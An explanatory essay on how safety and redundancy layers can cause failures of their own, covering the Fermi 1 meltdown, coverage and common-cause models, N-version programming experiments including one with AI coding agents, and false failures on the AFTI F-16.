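# When Added Safety and Monitoring Layers Cause Failures of Their Own

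## Protective layers and the failures they can add

Engineers often add *protective layers* to a system, which are parts that prevent, detect or contain failures or attacks but do none of the system's main work. Examples include a backup generator in a hospital, a second computer that can take over from the first, software that monitors a network for intruders, and filters around an AI model. But a protective layer can itself break or act at the wrong moment, and the result may be an *induced failure*, one that would not have happened without the layer. The partial meltdown of the Enrico Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan on October 5, 1966, is an unusually clear example.

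Fermi 1 was a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The sodium entered at the bottom of the vessel, where a steel cone turned the flow upward through the core. Late in construction, in 1959 according to Touran (2022), the builders screwed six triangular zirconium plates onto this cone. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, a column for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the plates were added in case the coolant stopped and the core melted. Molten fuel would then drop onto the cone, and the zirconium, which has a higher melting point than stainless steel, would help spread the fuel out so that it could cool. Two of the plates came loose and the sodium carried them upward. Later calculations and experiments indicated that two fuel assemblies lost about 97% of their coolant flow. Nearly 40% of one assembly melted, and about a quarter of the other. More than two years later, the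 plant's engineers were still removing plates. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, describes how they found the second loose plate, which seemed more likely than the first to have caused the blockage because it had a broad flat surface.

The operators had warnings before the meltdown. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), the sodium leaving some assemblies in June 1966 was 20 to 25% hotter than the sodium leaving others, and by August the gap was 40 to 47%. The operators thought the thermometers might be faulty and moved four assemblies to other positions to check. They then restarted the reactor, and the radiation alarms went off at about 15% power. A better reading of the temperatures would probably have saved the core, so the plates were not the only cause. But there would have been no blockage without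 the plates, which is enough to make the meltdown an induced failure. Lochbaum thinks the design reviewers could have prevented it by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose. The owners later concluded that a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible anyway, and they left the plates out. The reactor restarted after nearly four years and ran until 1972, according to Michigan News Source.

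### Terms

In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) considers *redundancy* the most important tool for making complex machines reliable. Redundancy means having more copies of a part than the work needs, so that some can fail. For example, a Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly fairly safely on one.

How much the spare copies help depends on how a part fails. In a *crash fault*, the part stops working entirely, as when a server loses power. If the other parts can reliably detect that it has stopped, the crash fault is also a *fail-stop fault*. A computer that signals on a dedicated wire as it shuts down comes close to this. A server at the far end of a slow network does not, because the other parts can't tell whether it has crashed or is just busy. In a *Byzantine fault*, the part may do anything, including sending different information to different parts. For example, a broken clock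 might give 10:00 to one computer and 10:05 to another at the same moment.

*Coverage* is the probability that a system detects a fault and handles it correctly once the fault has occurred. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth pitched upward by itself because an accelerometer had failed. According to Downer, the designers had assumed that a failed accelerometer would put out zero volts, but this one put out a high voltage, and the computer handled the fault incorrectly even though there was a backup.

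A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly independent parts from one shared cause. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had descended below the ash cloud. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

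A *false trip* is a protective action taken when nothing is wrong, such as a smoke detector halting a production line because of smoke from a toaster.

### When a layer pays

Whether a layer is worth having, as far as failures go, comes down to a comparison. It pays when

(rate of the harm) × (share stopped) × (cost of the harm) > (rate of induced failures) × (their cost) + (cost of false trips)

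with all the rates and the cost of false trips taken over the same period, say a year. On the left is the loss that the layer prevents, on the right the loss that it adds. At Fermi 1, if the owners were correct that the coolant could never stop completely, the first factor was zero and the plates could not have paid however firmly the builders had fixed them.

Downer describes an imaginary aircraft that needs only one working engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, and the chance that both fail without exploding is 0.09² = 0.81%, for a total of 2.80%. With four engines, the chance of an explosion rises to 3.94%, the chance that all four fail without exploding drops below 0.01%,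 and the total is 3.95%. The extra pair reduces the risk of losing all power by about 0.80 percentage points but increases the risk of an explosion by 1.95. Either event destroys the aircraft, so two engines are safer than four.

However, the answer depends heavily on the share of engine failures that are explosions, which the designer of a new engine would have trouble knowing. If only one failure in a hundred is an explosion, the totals become 1.18% for two engines and 0.41% for four, which makes four engines much safer. Boeing has argued in the same way, with quite different probabilities, that its 777 is safer with two engines than it would be with four. Boeing may be right, although it also had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it was selling a two-engined aircraft.

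Outside such examples, people can rarely count both the failures a layer prevented and those it caused. A prevented failure leaves little record. The backup starts, the lights stay on, and nobody can say with confidence what would have happened otherwise. Cook, a physician, argues in his short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* that designed safety components block most sequences of small faults before they grow into accidents. Investigators don't write reports on these prevented accidents, but they do report the failures that layers cause, or at least the large ones, so anyone who learns about protective layers from accident reports will get too negative a picture of them.

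Cook points out that when people change a system to get rid of frequent small failures, they may open a path to rare large ones, which are hard to foresee, and that they pay attention mostly to the expected benefits. Because the large failures are so rare, several more changes may follow before one happens, making it difficult to trace the accident to the change that made it possible. So a designer choosing a protective layer tends to assume it will add no failures, while an investigator years later has evidence of the failures it added and almost none of those it prevented. A list of accidents caused by safety devices, however long, cannot show whether the devices do more harm than good unless we also know how often they worked.

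### Perrow, Sagan and Downer

The best-known version of the suspicion that safety devices cause accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who began developing it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He identified two properties of technical systems. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part rapidly alters others, leaving little time to step in. In a system with both properties, small failures that would be harmless alone can combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable.

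A safety device is one more part with its own connections, so it adds interactions that nobody foresees. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises the argument that every effort to make a complex and tightly coupled system safer also makes it more complex, and therefore more prone to accidents. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system if an accident in it would have extremely serious consequences. He suggested that the Space Shuttle had so much redundancy that even its designers could not predict how it would work. But he accepted redundancy in some cases, writing that four engines are better than two. Downer quotes this claim, then argues against it using the imaginary aircraft.

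The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the argument to nuclear weapons. According to Downer, Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning system had nearly started nuclear wars. In a 2004 article, Sagan extended the argument to redundancy in organisations, warning that adding guards at a nuclear site may reduce security by adding complexity, encouraging shirking and creating a false sense of safety.

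Downer's own concern is what anyone can know about a redundant system. American aviation regulators require that a safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. That is about 114,000 years, so no laboratory test of a single unit could show that it meets the requirement. Redundancy appears to let engineers demonstrate much higher reliability without longer tests. If two independent units each have a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period, the probability that both will fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million.

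The calculation holds only if the units fail independently, which is very hard to verify. Engineers would have to test the pair to measure how often both units fail together, and for the rates that matter that test would again be impossibly long. Instead, they try to make the units independent by having different teams build them in different ways. But teams with similar training and similar specifications tend to arrive at similar designs, and a swan that is too heavy for one engine is also too heavy for the other, even if different teams designed them. Experiments that Downer cites found that varied designs do better than identical copies but worse than full independence would predict, so the gain is real but engineers cannot quantify it exactly.

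Redundancy has two further problems, even when the copies differ from each other. First, some part has to detect that a unit has failed and switch to another, and that part must be at least as reliable as the most critical task that depends on it. Duplicating it doesn't solve the problem, because the duplicates would need another part to choose between them, and so on. Engineers sometimes leave the choice to the pilot. Regulators assess pilots separately from airframes, so this removes the problem from the airframe assessment, whether or not it makes the aircraft safer. Second, failures can spread. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. Each system had its own pumps, power sources and fluid, and the aviation community had considered a triple hydraulic failure impossible.

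Downer accepts that airliners generally turn out as safe as regulators predict, and he does not claim that redundancy is ineffective. He attributes the accuracy of the predictions less to the calculations than to regulators' insistence that new aircraft closely resemble old ones, which lets them judge new designs largely by their predecessors' service record. Aviation therefore has something like a measurement of how designs, including their protective layers, behave in use. An industry with a shorter history relies mostly on multiplying failure probabilities and has more reason to doubt the result.

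### The reply from safety engineering

Dulac and colleagues, writing from an engineering perspective, find Perrow's argument about redundancy compelling, and they add that the software that manages redundant parts is often so complex that it introduces errors of its own. They object, however, that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Spare parts and add-on protection bring complexity, but other safety measures can reduce both the complexity and the coupling that Perrow blamed for accidents. Designers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove connections between parts, or shape plugs so that a wire fits only where it belongs. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with few, strictly limited handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone has time to correct a mistake.

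They also observe that spare copies protect against random breakdowns, but that many accidents in complex systems involve no breakdown. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook spurious signals from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both did what their designers intended. A second computer running the same software would also have shut off the engines.

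The reply succeeds against Perrow's general conclusion but is weaker as a guide to what to build. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, but they cite only Leveson's textbook *Safeware* in support and give no figures. Their list of better methods also includes monitoring and interlocks (devices that block an action until it is safe), and elsewhere they recommend lifeboats. All of these add parts that can fail. Their example of harm from redundancy is Fermi 1, but the zirconium plates there were not spare copies of anything, and Dulac and colleagues wrongly say that the accident disabled the reactor permanently. The useful distinction seems to be between measures that remove something from a system and measures that add something, and the second group includes much more than redundancy.

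The owners of Fermi 1 removed the plates, which had no remaining purpose, but they also fitted flow guards at the inlets of all the fuel assemblies in the high-pressure region of the core and added a new neutron monitor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the government's expert reviewers, agreed in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) that the guards made the plant safer and that it could run again. Cook complains that remedies after an accident usually make a system more complex. The guards dealt with a danger that had actually occurred, which is a better case than anyone had made for the plates. But they were also pieces of metal in the path of the coolant, and the question Lochbaum wished the first reviewers had asked applied to them too.

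## When extra copies stop improving reliability

If n copies fail independently, each with probability q over some period, and one working copy is enough, the whole system fails with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.01, each extra copy makes the system a hundred times less likely to fail, and only cost, weight or space would give a designer a reason to stop adding them.

The arithmetic assumes that the system copes with every failure as long as one good copy remains. If it sometimes doesn't, an extra copy can make the system less reliable. The arithmetic also assumes that the copies fail independently. If they share weaknesses, extra copies stop helping far sooner than qⁿ suggests.

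### Failures that the system mishandles

Suppose the system handles a failed copy correctly with probability c, its coverage, and that any failure it mishandles brings down everything. For example, a failed computer that keeps sending wrong commands to a shared motor can do harm however many healthy computers sit beside it. Over the period, each copy then does one of three things:

- it works, with probability 1 − q
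- it fails and the system handles the failure, with probability qc
- it fails and the system mishandles the failure, with probability q(1 − c)

The system survives if there is no mishandled failure and at least one copy still works. The probability of no mishandled failure among n copies is (1 − q + qc)ⁿ. This includes the case in which every copy fails and the system handles each failure correctly but has nothing left to run on, which has probability (qc)ⁿ. Subtracting that case gives the reliability:

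R = (1 − q + qc)ⁿ − (qc)ⁿ

The probability of system failure is 1 − R. For q = 0.01 it comes out as follows.

| Copies | Perfect coverage | c = 0.999 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.00 × 10⁻⁴ |

With coverage of 0.99, the second copy makes the system more than thirty times as reliable, but the third makes it slightly worse. Every copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mishandled failure. The third copy adds that risk and removes one of about the same size, the risk that the first two copies will both fail. The fourth copy adds the same risk again but removes a risk of only about 1 in a million, so it adds about 100 times as much risk as it removes.

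More generally, going from n copies to n + 1 pays only if

(qc)ⁿ(1 − qc) > q(1 − c)(1 − q + qc)ⁿ

For a second copy this simplifies to c > ½, whatever q is. For a third copy, the share of failures that the system mishandles, 1 − c, must be below roughly q, and for a fourth below roughly q². So the more reliable the parts are, the better the coverage has to be before a third or fourth copy is worth adding. Improving the coverage is often better than adding a copy. With two copies, raising c from 0.99 to 0.995 cuts the probability of system failure by a third, to 1.99 × 10⁻⁴.

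The formula may understate the benefit of a third copy, however, because it assumes the same coverage for any number of copies. When two computers disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which. With three, the odd one out is usually the faulty one. If the third copy raised coverage from 0.99 to 0.999, the probability of system failure would drop almost tenfold, from 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.10 × 10⁻⁵. The designer therefore needs to know how the third copy changes coverage, bearing in mind that the comparison logic can also fail.

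The formula also overstates the harm from spares that fail quietly. An idle spare that fails does not bring the system down, although it leaves fewer working copies than the operators believe. Downer cites the rudder control on the Boeing 737, which had one slide that did most of the work and another in reserve. In May 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration objected that the reserve slide could fail without anyone noticing, so the aircraft might fly for long periods with no backup.

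Repairable systems are even more sensitive to coverage. In *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, Arnold (1973) studied duplicated systems of this kind at Bell Telephone Laboratories. He pointed out that there are generally some single faults that can put such a system out of service, although in principle it takes two. He showed that even a few of these single faults can greatly shorten the average time between system failures. For example, suppose that each of two units fails once a year and takes about nine hours, a thousandth of a year, to repair. With perfect coverage, the system goes down only if the second unit fails during those nine hours, which happens about once in 500 years. If the system mishandles just 1% of failures, it goes down about once in 45 years.

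Trying to recover from transient errors, which go away by themselves, can also make a system less reliable unless its error detection is nearly perfect. Dugan and Trivedi (1989) found this in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, where they modelled systems that attempt recovery instead of switching off the unit at once. For example, a unit with a permanent fault can appear to have recovered and stay in service.

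### Causes that strike every copy

Perfect coverage would still not rescue qⁿ if one cause could disable all the copies. The simplest way to allow for this is the *beta-factor model*, in which a fraction β of each copy's failures come from causes that strike every copy at once and the rest are independent. For two copies, the probability of system failure is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the figure for independent copies. A third copy lowers it by only about 7%, and further copies can't bring it below βq = 0.001. In this model, extra copies soon become a waste of money, but they never increase the risk. They can increase it when coverage is imperfect.

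Under the model, two copies can be at most 1/β times as reliable as one, however good each copy is. In Downer's example, two units that each fail with probability 0.0001 seemed to be ten thousand times as reliable as one. If a tenth of each unit's failures have a shared cause, the pair is only ten times as reliable.

β depends on the installation as well as on the parts. Two pumps in the same basement flood together, and two pumps in different buildings probably don't. Downer adds some less obvious routes. Identical parts that run side by side wear at the same rate, so they may fail at about the same time, and vibration or moisture can damage a spare while it lies idle. An engineer who puts β at 0.01 rather than 0.1 in the example above gets a failure probability more than five times lower without changing anything in the machine. As with independence itself, testing can rarely show which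 estimate is right.

### Copies that contain the same mistake

On June 4, 1996, the European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke up with four uninsured satellites on board. Downer explains that the software in the guidance computer had generated a number too large for it to handle, and the computer shut down. The identical backup computer had shut down for the same reason within milliseconds of the first. Shutting down is a sensible response to a random breakdown, because the other computer can take over. But neither computer had broken down. The mistake was in the software they shared, so β was 1 and adding more identical computers would not have helped.

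An obvious remedy is to make the copies different. In *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. All the programs run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer. If different programmers make unrelated mistakes, most mistakes will be outvoted. Some advocates thought voting would work so well that each program could be less reliable than one used alone, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

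*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether mistakes in separately written programs are unrelated. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with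 those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, recalculates that if failures were independent, only 127 inputs would be expected to cause joint failures. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at their chosen confidence level.

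About half of the faults found occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic but not always with computer rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. The students who made the same mistakes were often on opposite sides of the country, so contact between them can't explain the result.

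### Why independent programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this could happen. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on it. An easy input has θ near 0, and an input that catches out a third of programmers has θ = ⅓. If p is the average of θ over the inputs that the program will meet in use, then one randomly chosen program fails with probability p. Two programs chosen separately both fail with probability

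average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

If two programs each fail on a random input with probability p, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². When some inputs are harder than others, the variance in difficulty across inputs is added to p². That variance is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even when their programmers never communicate and make their mistakes separately.

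The effect can be large. Suppose that on 1% of inputs, each independently written program has a 10% chance of failing, and that no program fails on the other 99%. One program then fails on a random input with probability 0.001. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundred times as often.

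Voting can even reduce reliability. On an input where θ is above ½, most programmers get the answer wrong, and a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee's formula allows for a best number of versions. Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs, 0.6 on another 1%, and zero on the rest. A single program fails on 0.700% of inputs, a group of three on 0.676%, five on 0.691%, and seven on 0.713%, so three versions are best and seven are worse than one.

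In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at most eight of the 27 programs failed on the same input, so voting helped, though much less than advocates had hoped. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three failed on 0.004%, about an 18-fold improvement. The programs' individual failure counts imply that the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if their failures had been independent.

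Designers can also choose versions deliberately instead of at random. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the probability that two different methods both fail as the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulty across inputs. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods could achieve this in principle. Designers therefore have reason to choose methods with different weak points, which hiring a second team does not ensure. The same applies when they use differently written software to protect Byzantine-tolerant systems.

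### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted the criticisms and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that the programming was casual and that 200 tests were far too few, so the result applied only to poor software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 tests only checked that the programs were fit for the experiment. The programs were also better than those in the critics' own published experiments. In one of Kelly's experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose. A separate comparison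 by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures. Test writers may well overlook the same cases as programmers.

Another objection was that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. The specification ran to six pages, compared with 64 in a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it left the choice of method to the programmer, while the longer one prescribed the algorithms and even some intermediate results. That answers the point about diversity well but not the point about size, because both sets of programs were tiny by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other applications.

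The critics also pointed to different results in Los Angeles, where programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. But the researchers there counted faults and did not test whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure seems to me the most important one for practice. Restated carefully, it is that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when a majority of its programs agree on the *same* wrong answer. If they fail in different ways, the voter can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed, and that voting separately on each of the 241 results had made no difference to their figures. Whether that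 reply is enough depends on whether the machine can safely stop. In a railway control system in Gothenburg that they described in 1986, the signals turned red if its two programs disagreed. Stopping trains is usually safe, so a detected disagreement there causes a delay rather than a disaster, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

The result also held up in a second, somewhat smaller study. David Eckhardt of NASA led a team, including Kelly, from four universities. They produced 20 programs from one specification and ran them on 921,000 inputs. Their report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, begins by noting that hardware copies wear out independently but software copies don't necessarily fail independently. According to Knight and Leveson, the team also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Groups of three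 again failed much less often than single programs, on 0.02% of inputs instead of 0.6%.

Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for the extreme reliability that regulators demand of critical aircraft systems, but they never concluded that it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at that level of reliability. Knight and Leveson also noted that, among those running these university experiments, only Shimeall and Leveson had asked whether the money for extra versions would be better spent testing a single program or mathematically proving it correct.

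### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Cost was long the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, but AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help, have largely removed it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language, drawn from five tools, 23 models and three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screen of 200 tests and were then run on one million random inputs.

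More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Using different languages or tools did not prevent shared failures, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly concludes that they don't fit. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but their own examination of the code points mainly to ordinary mistakes like this one. The clearest real ambiguity in the specification, about how to measure an angle,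 affected only two of the fifteen conditions.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers call this clear evidence in favour of N-version programming with coding agents.

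The published counts suggest a more modest conclusion, that extra copies help only a little on inputs where many programs fail together. The counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A group of three would then fail on those inputs if it contained at least two of the 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups. That gives an average of 131 failures per group, which matches the average that remained after voting. On those inputs, a randomly chosen program would have a 37.5% chance of being wrong, a group of three 31%, and a group of five about 27%.

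Most of the improvement came from outvoting failures that only one program made, and one very bad program accounted for more than half of all failures in the experiment. Protection against such a program is useful because nobody knew in advance which one it was. But it failed on about 1% of inputs, so it had only about a 12% chance of passing the 200-test screen, and a thousand tests would almost certainly have caught it. The experiment also used one specification and ran each combination once, so a repeat might produce a different number of bad programs.

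Extra versions may be more useful before a system goes into service than during operation. On the 419 shared inputs, the other 30 programs were right, so comparing the programs would have revealed a disagreement every time, and an engineer could have investigated and corrected the geometry in all 18. During operation there is no time to investigate, so the voter has to accept the majority result. Comparison cannot reveal a mistake that every program makes, but correcting a fault removes it from every copy, while voting leaves it in place for the next input.

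## Redundancy management as a source of failures in flight control

*Redundancy management* is the logic that compares redundant copies of a component, declares some of them failed, and chooses which to use. When three flight computers disagree about how far to move an aircraft's tail, this logic must choose within a fraction of a second, before anyone could work out which computer is right. It can fail by keeping a faulty computer or by rejecting a healthy one.

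The second mistake happened repeatedly on the AFTI F-16, a modified fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy flew in 1982 and 1983 to test new control technology. Mackall, a NASA engineer who worked on the programme, describes it in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (1988).

### Comparing three channels

The AFTI F-16 had three digital flight computers, each with its own copy of most sensors. A computer with its inputs and outputs is called a *channel*. Earlier aircraft had needed four channels to keep flying normally after any two failures. The AFTI designers hoped to save the cost of the fourth by making the system choose correctly between the last two channels, and the specification required a 95% chance that it would. In the terms of the previous section, that is a coverage of 0.95 for second failures.

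The computers first compared sensor readings. Each computer sampled its own sensors and sent the values to the other two, so all three had three readings of each quantity, such as how fast the nose was rising. If the readings agreed to within a threshold, each computer used their average. If one reading stayed too far from the other two for too long, the computers excluded it and averaged the rest. If they could not resolve a second failure of the same type of sensor, they switched to *control laws* (the formulas that turn readings and pilot inputs into commands) that did not use that sensor type.

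The second comparison was between the commands that each computer calculated for seven control surfaces. A command counted as failed if it differed from the others by more than 15% of the surface's full range in four successive calculations, which took about 62 milliseconds. A computer that failed on three or more surfaces could no longer help control the aircraft, although the others could still use its sensors. In normal operation, all three channels sent channel B's commands to the surfaces. An analogue backup that did not depend on the digital software could take over if the digital system failed.

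### Computers without a common clock

The contractor, General Dynamics, left the three computers unsynchronised, with no common clock. It believed that synchronising them would create a single point of failure, because lightning or electromagnetic interference might then upset all three together.

Computers that sample a moving control stick at slightly different moments read slightly different values. To limit these differences, the designers had the computers sample the sensors at four times the basic control rate of 64 cycles a second. They calculated that even if the pilot pushed the stick from zero to full command in a tenth of a second, the channels would differ by less than 4%.

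Mackall (1983) explains in *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience* that the control laws often multiplied these small differences, so three inputs that passed the first comparison could produce three outputs that failed the second. During ground tests, the engineers reduced the multiplication to stop these false failures, which changed how the aircraft flew.

They also loosened the second threshold to 15% plus the distance the surface had moved in the previous calculation, so a surface that had moved by 5% of its range had a threshold of 20%. A looser threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets larger real errors through. Even the original 15% allowed an error of 3.75 degrees in the horizontal tail. At low altitude and high speed, an error that size would jolt the aircraft by more than 3 g, well beyond what the specification permitted.

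### Flight 44

On flight 44, healthy computers excluded each other in the following way:

1. The pilot was flying at 170 knots in one of the combat modes, with full rudder pedal.
2. Sensor noise and the difference in sampling times gave the three computers airspeeds that differed by 3 knots.
3. In these modes the control laws removed pedal commands below 170 knots, to keep the aircraft controllable. Because the computers had different airspeeds, each let through a different amount of the pedal command.
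4. Each computer used that amount as the starting value of an integrator, a calculation that adds up its input over time. The three integrators started from different values, and the commands for the canards, two small fins below the engine inlet, drifted apart.
5. Each computer found that the other two disagreed with it and declared both of them failed.

No hardware had failed. The system should have switched to the analogue backup, but the designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible, and the logic made no provision for them. The pilot could not reset the system but landed safely with one digital channel in control.

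The single-channel failures that the system reported on flights 23 and 28 had been warnings, and the programme had accepted the risk that random timing differences might one day affect several channels at once.

### The other anomalies

A repair for a similar fault shows how hard these problems were to test for. A software switch had changed position in only one channel, so that channel took a different path through the control laws from the others. The engineers changed the software so that the three channels voted on the switch's position, and the new version passed extensive simulation. But the false failure came back on the first attempt to repeat the manoeuvre in flight. The software took the vote correctly but then used the old, unvoted value. The simulations had missed this because they left out sensor noise and because the timing between the computers was random.

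On flight 15, a system outside the flight computers that relayed the pilot's choice of flight mode failed and requested a mode change 50 times a second. The flight computers changed mode five times a second, and the pilot thought the air was rough. Later simulation indicated that if the pilot had been manoeuvring, the computers would have mistaken the differences between modes for failures, and the aircraft would have switched to its analogue backup.

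On flight 36 the aircraft went out of control for about three seconds because of an error in modelling its aerodynamics. While it was sideways to the airflow, the fuselage blocked an air-data probe. The wide threshold let the false reading through, and the computers adjusted their control laws to it at different moments. This did no harm, but Mackall reports that in other flight conditions the same single sensor failure would have disabled the entire digital system, despite its three computers.

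Voltage detectors caused one false trip. Emergency generators on F-16s had sometimes produced too high a voltage, so the AFTI designers added detectors that would disconnect the supply above 35 volts and leave the flight computers on batteries. While practising for an engine failure, a pilot turned on the emergency power unit with the engine running fast. The output of a small last-resort generator peaked at 36 volts, and the detectors disconnected both it and the main supply. With no load, the generator rose to 40 volts, which kept the main supply disconnected even though every component was working within its specification.

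### How many failures were real

Mackall counted 15 false failures in 118 flights, about one every eight flights. Three more failures were never explained, and only one other was a real failure, caused by a pin that had slipped back in the wiring. The 1988 report instead lists 15 entries, some covering repeated events. It attributes nine to "system integration", meaning parts designed separately did not work together, and one to hardware.

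The automatic preflight test found four real hardware faults and one error in its own software. A separate list gives seven kinds of test failure that came from system integration, some of which happened many times. In one, the test missed a fault in the analogue backup because engineers had modified the backup without updating the test.

The three computers themselves were much more reliable than predicted. They had three failures in 6,200 hours of ground running, or one per 6,200 hours for each computer, compared with a prediction of one per 1,200. Mackall concluded that design oversights had caused more anomalies and taken up more flight-test time than component failures had.

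Most of these oversights were in the software's specification, which covered failed components but not the false detection of failures. Because the software met that specification, testing the hardware or the software alone would not have revealed these oversights. Only testing the two together could have, but nobody could test every possible timing relationship between three unsynchronised computers.

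Like the specification, the usual reliability calculation leaves out failures that occur without a hardware fault, as on flight 44, because coverage measures only what happens after a fault. If e is the probability that the comparison logic disables a system in which nothing has failed, the probability of system failure is at least e, however reliable the parts are. Johnson and Butler (1991), in *Design for Validation*, warn that a reliability model gives "useless" numbers if the redundancy management can diagnose a good processor as failed.

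Even ordinary fault coverage takes extensive testing to measure. In one of their examples, a five-processor system must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion, so its designers would have to show that it handles more than 99.99982% of single faults. They would need to inject over a million faults, which would take almost two years of nonstop testing at one fault a minute. The tests could still miss a failure like the one on flight 44, which happened without a component fault, because each test starts by injecting one.

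Johnson and Butler recommend designs simple enough that a mathematical proof can replace such tests. They concede that a proof is only as good as the requirements it starts from, and AFTI is a good example. Its software mostly met the specification, so a proof that it did could have succeeded.

### What Mackall recommended

Mackall wanted future specifications to treat the false detection of a failure as unacceptable if it made the system lose a spare. Engineers would then test every comparison with the noisiest and fastest-changing inputs that the sensors could physically produce.

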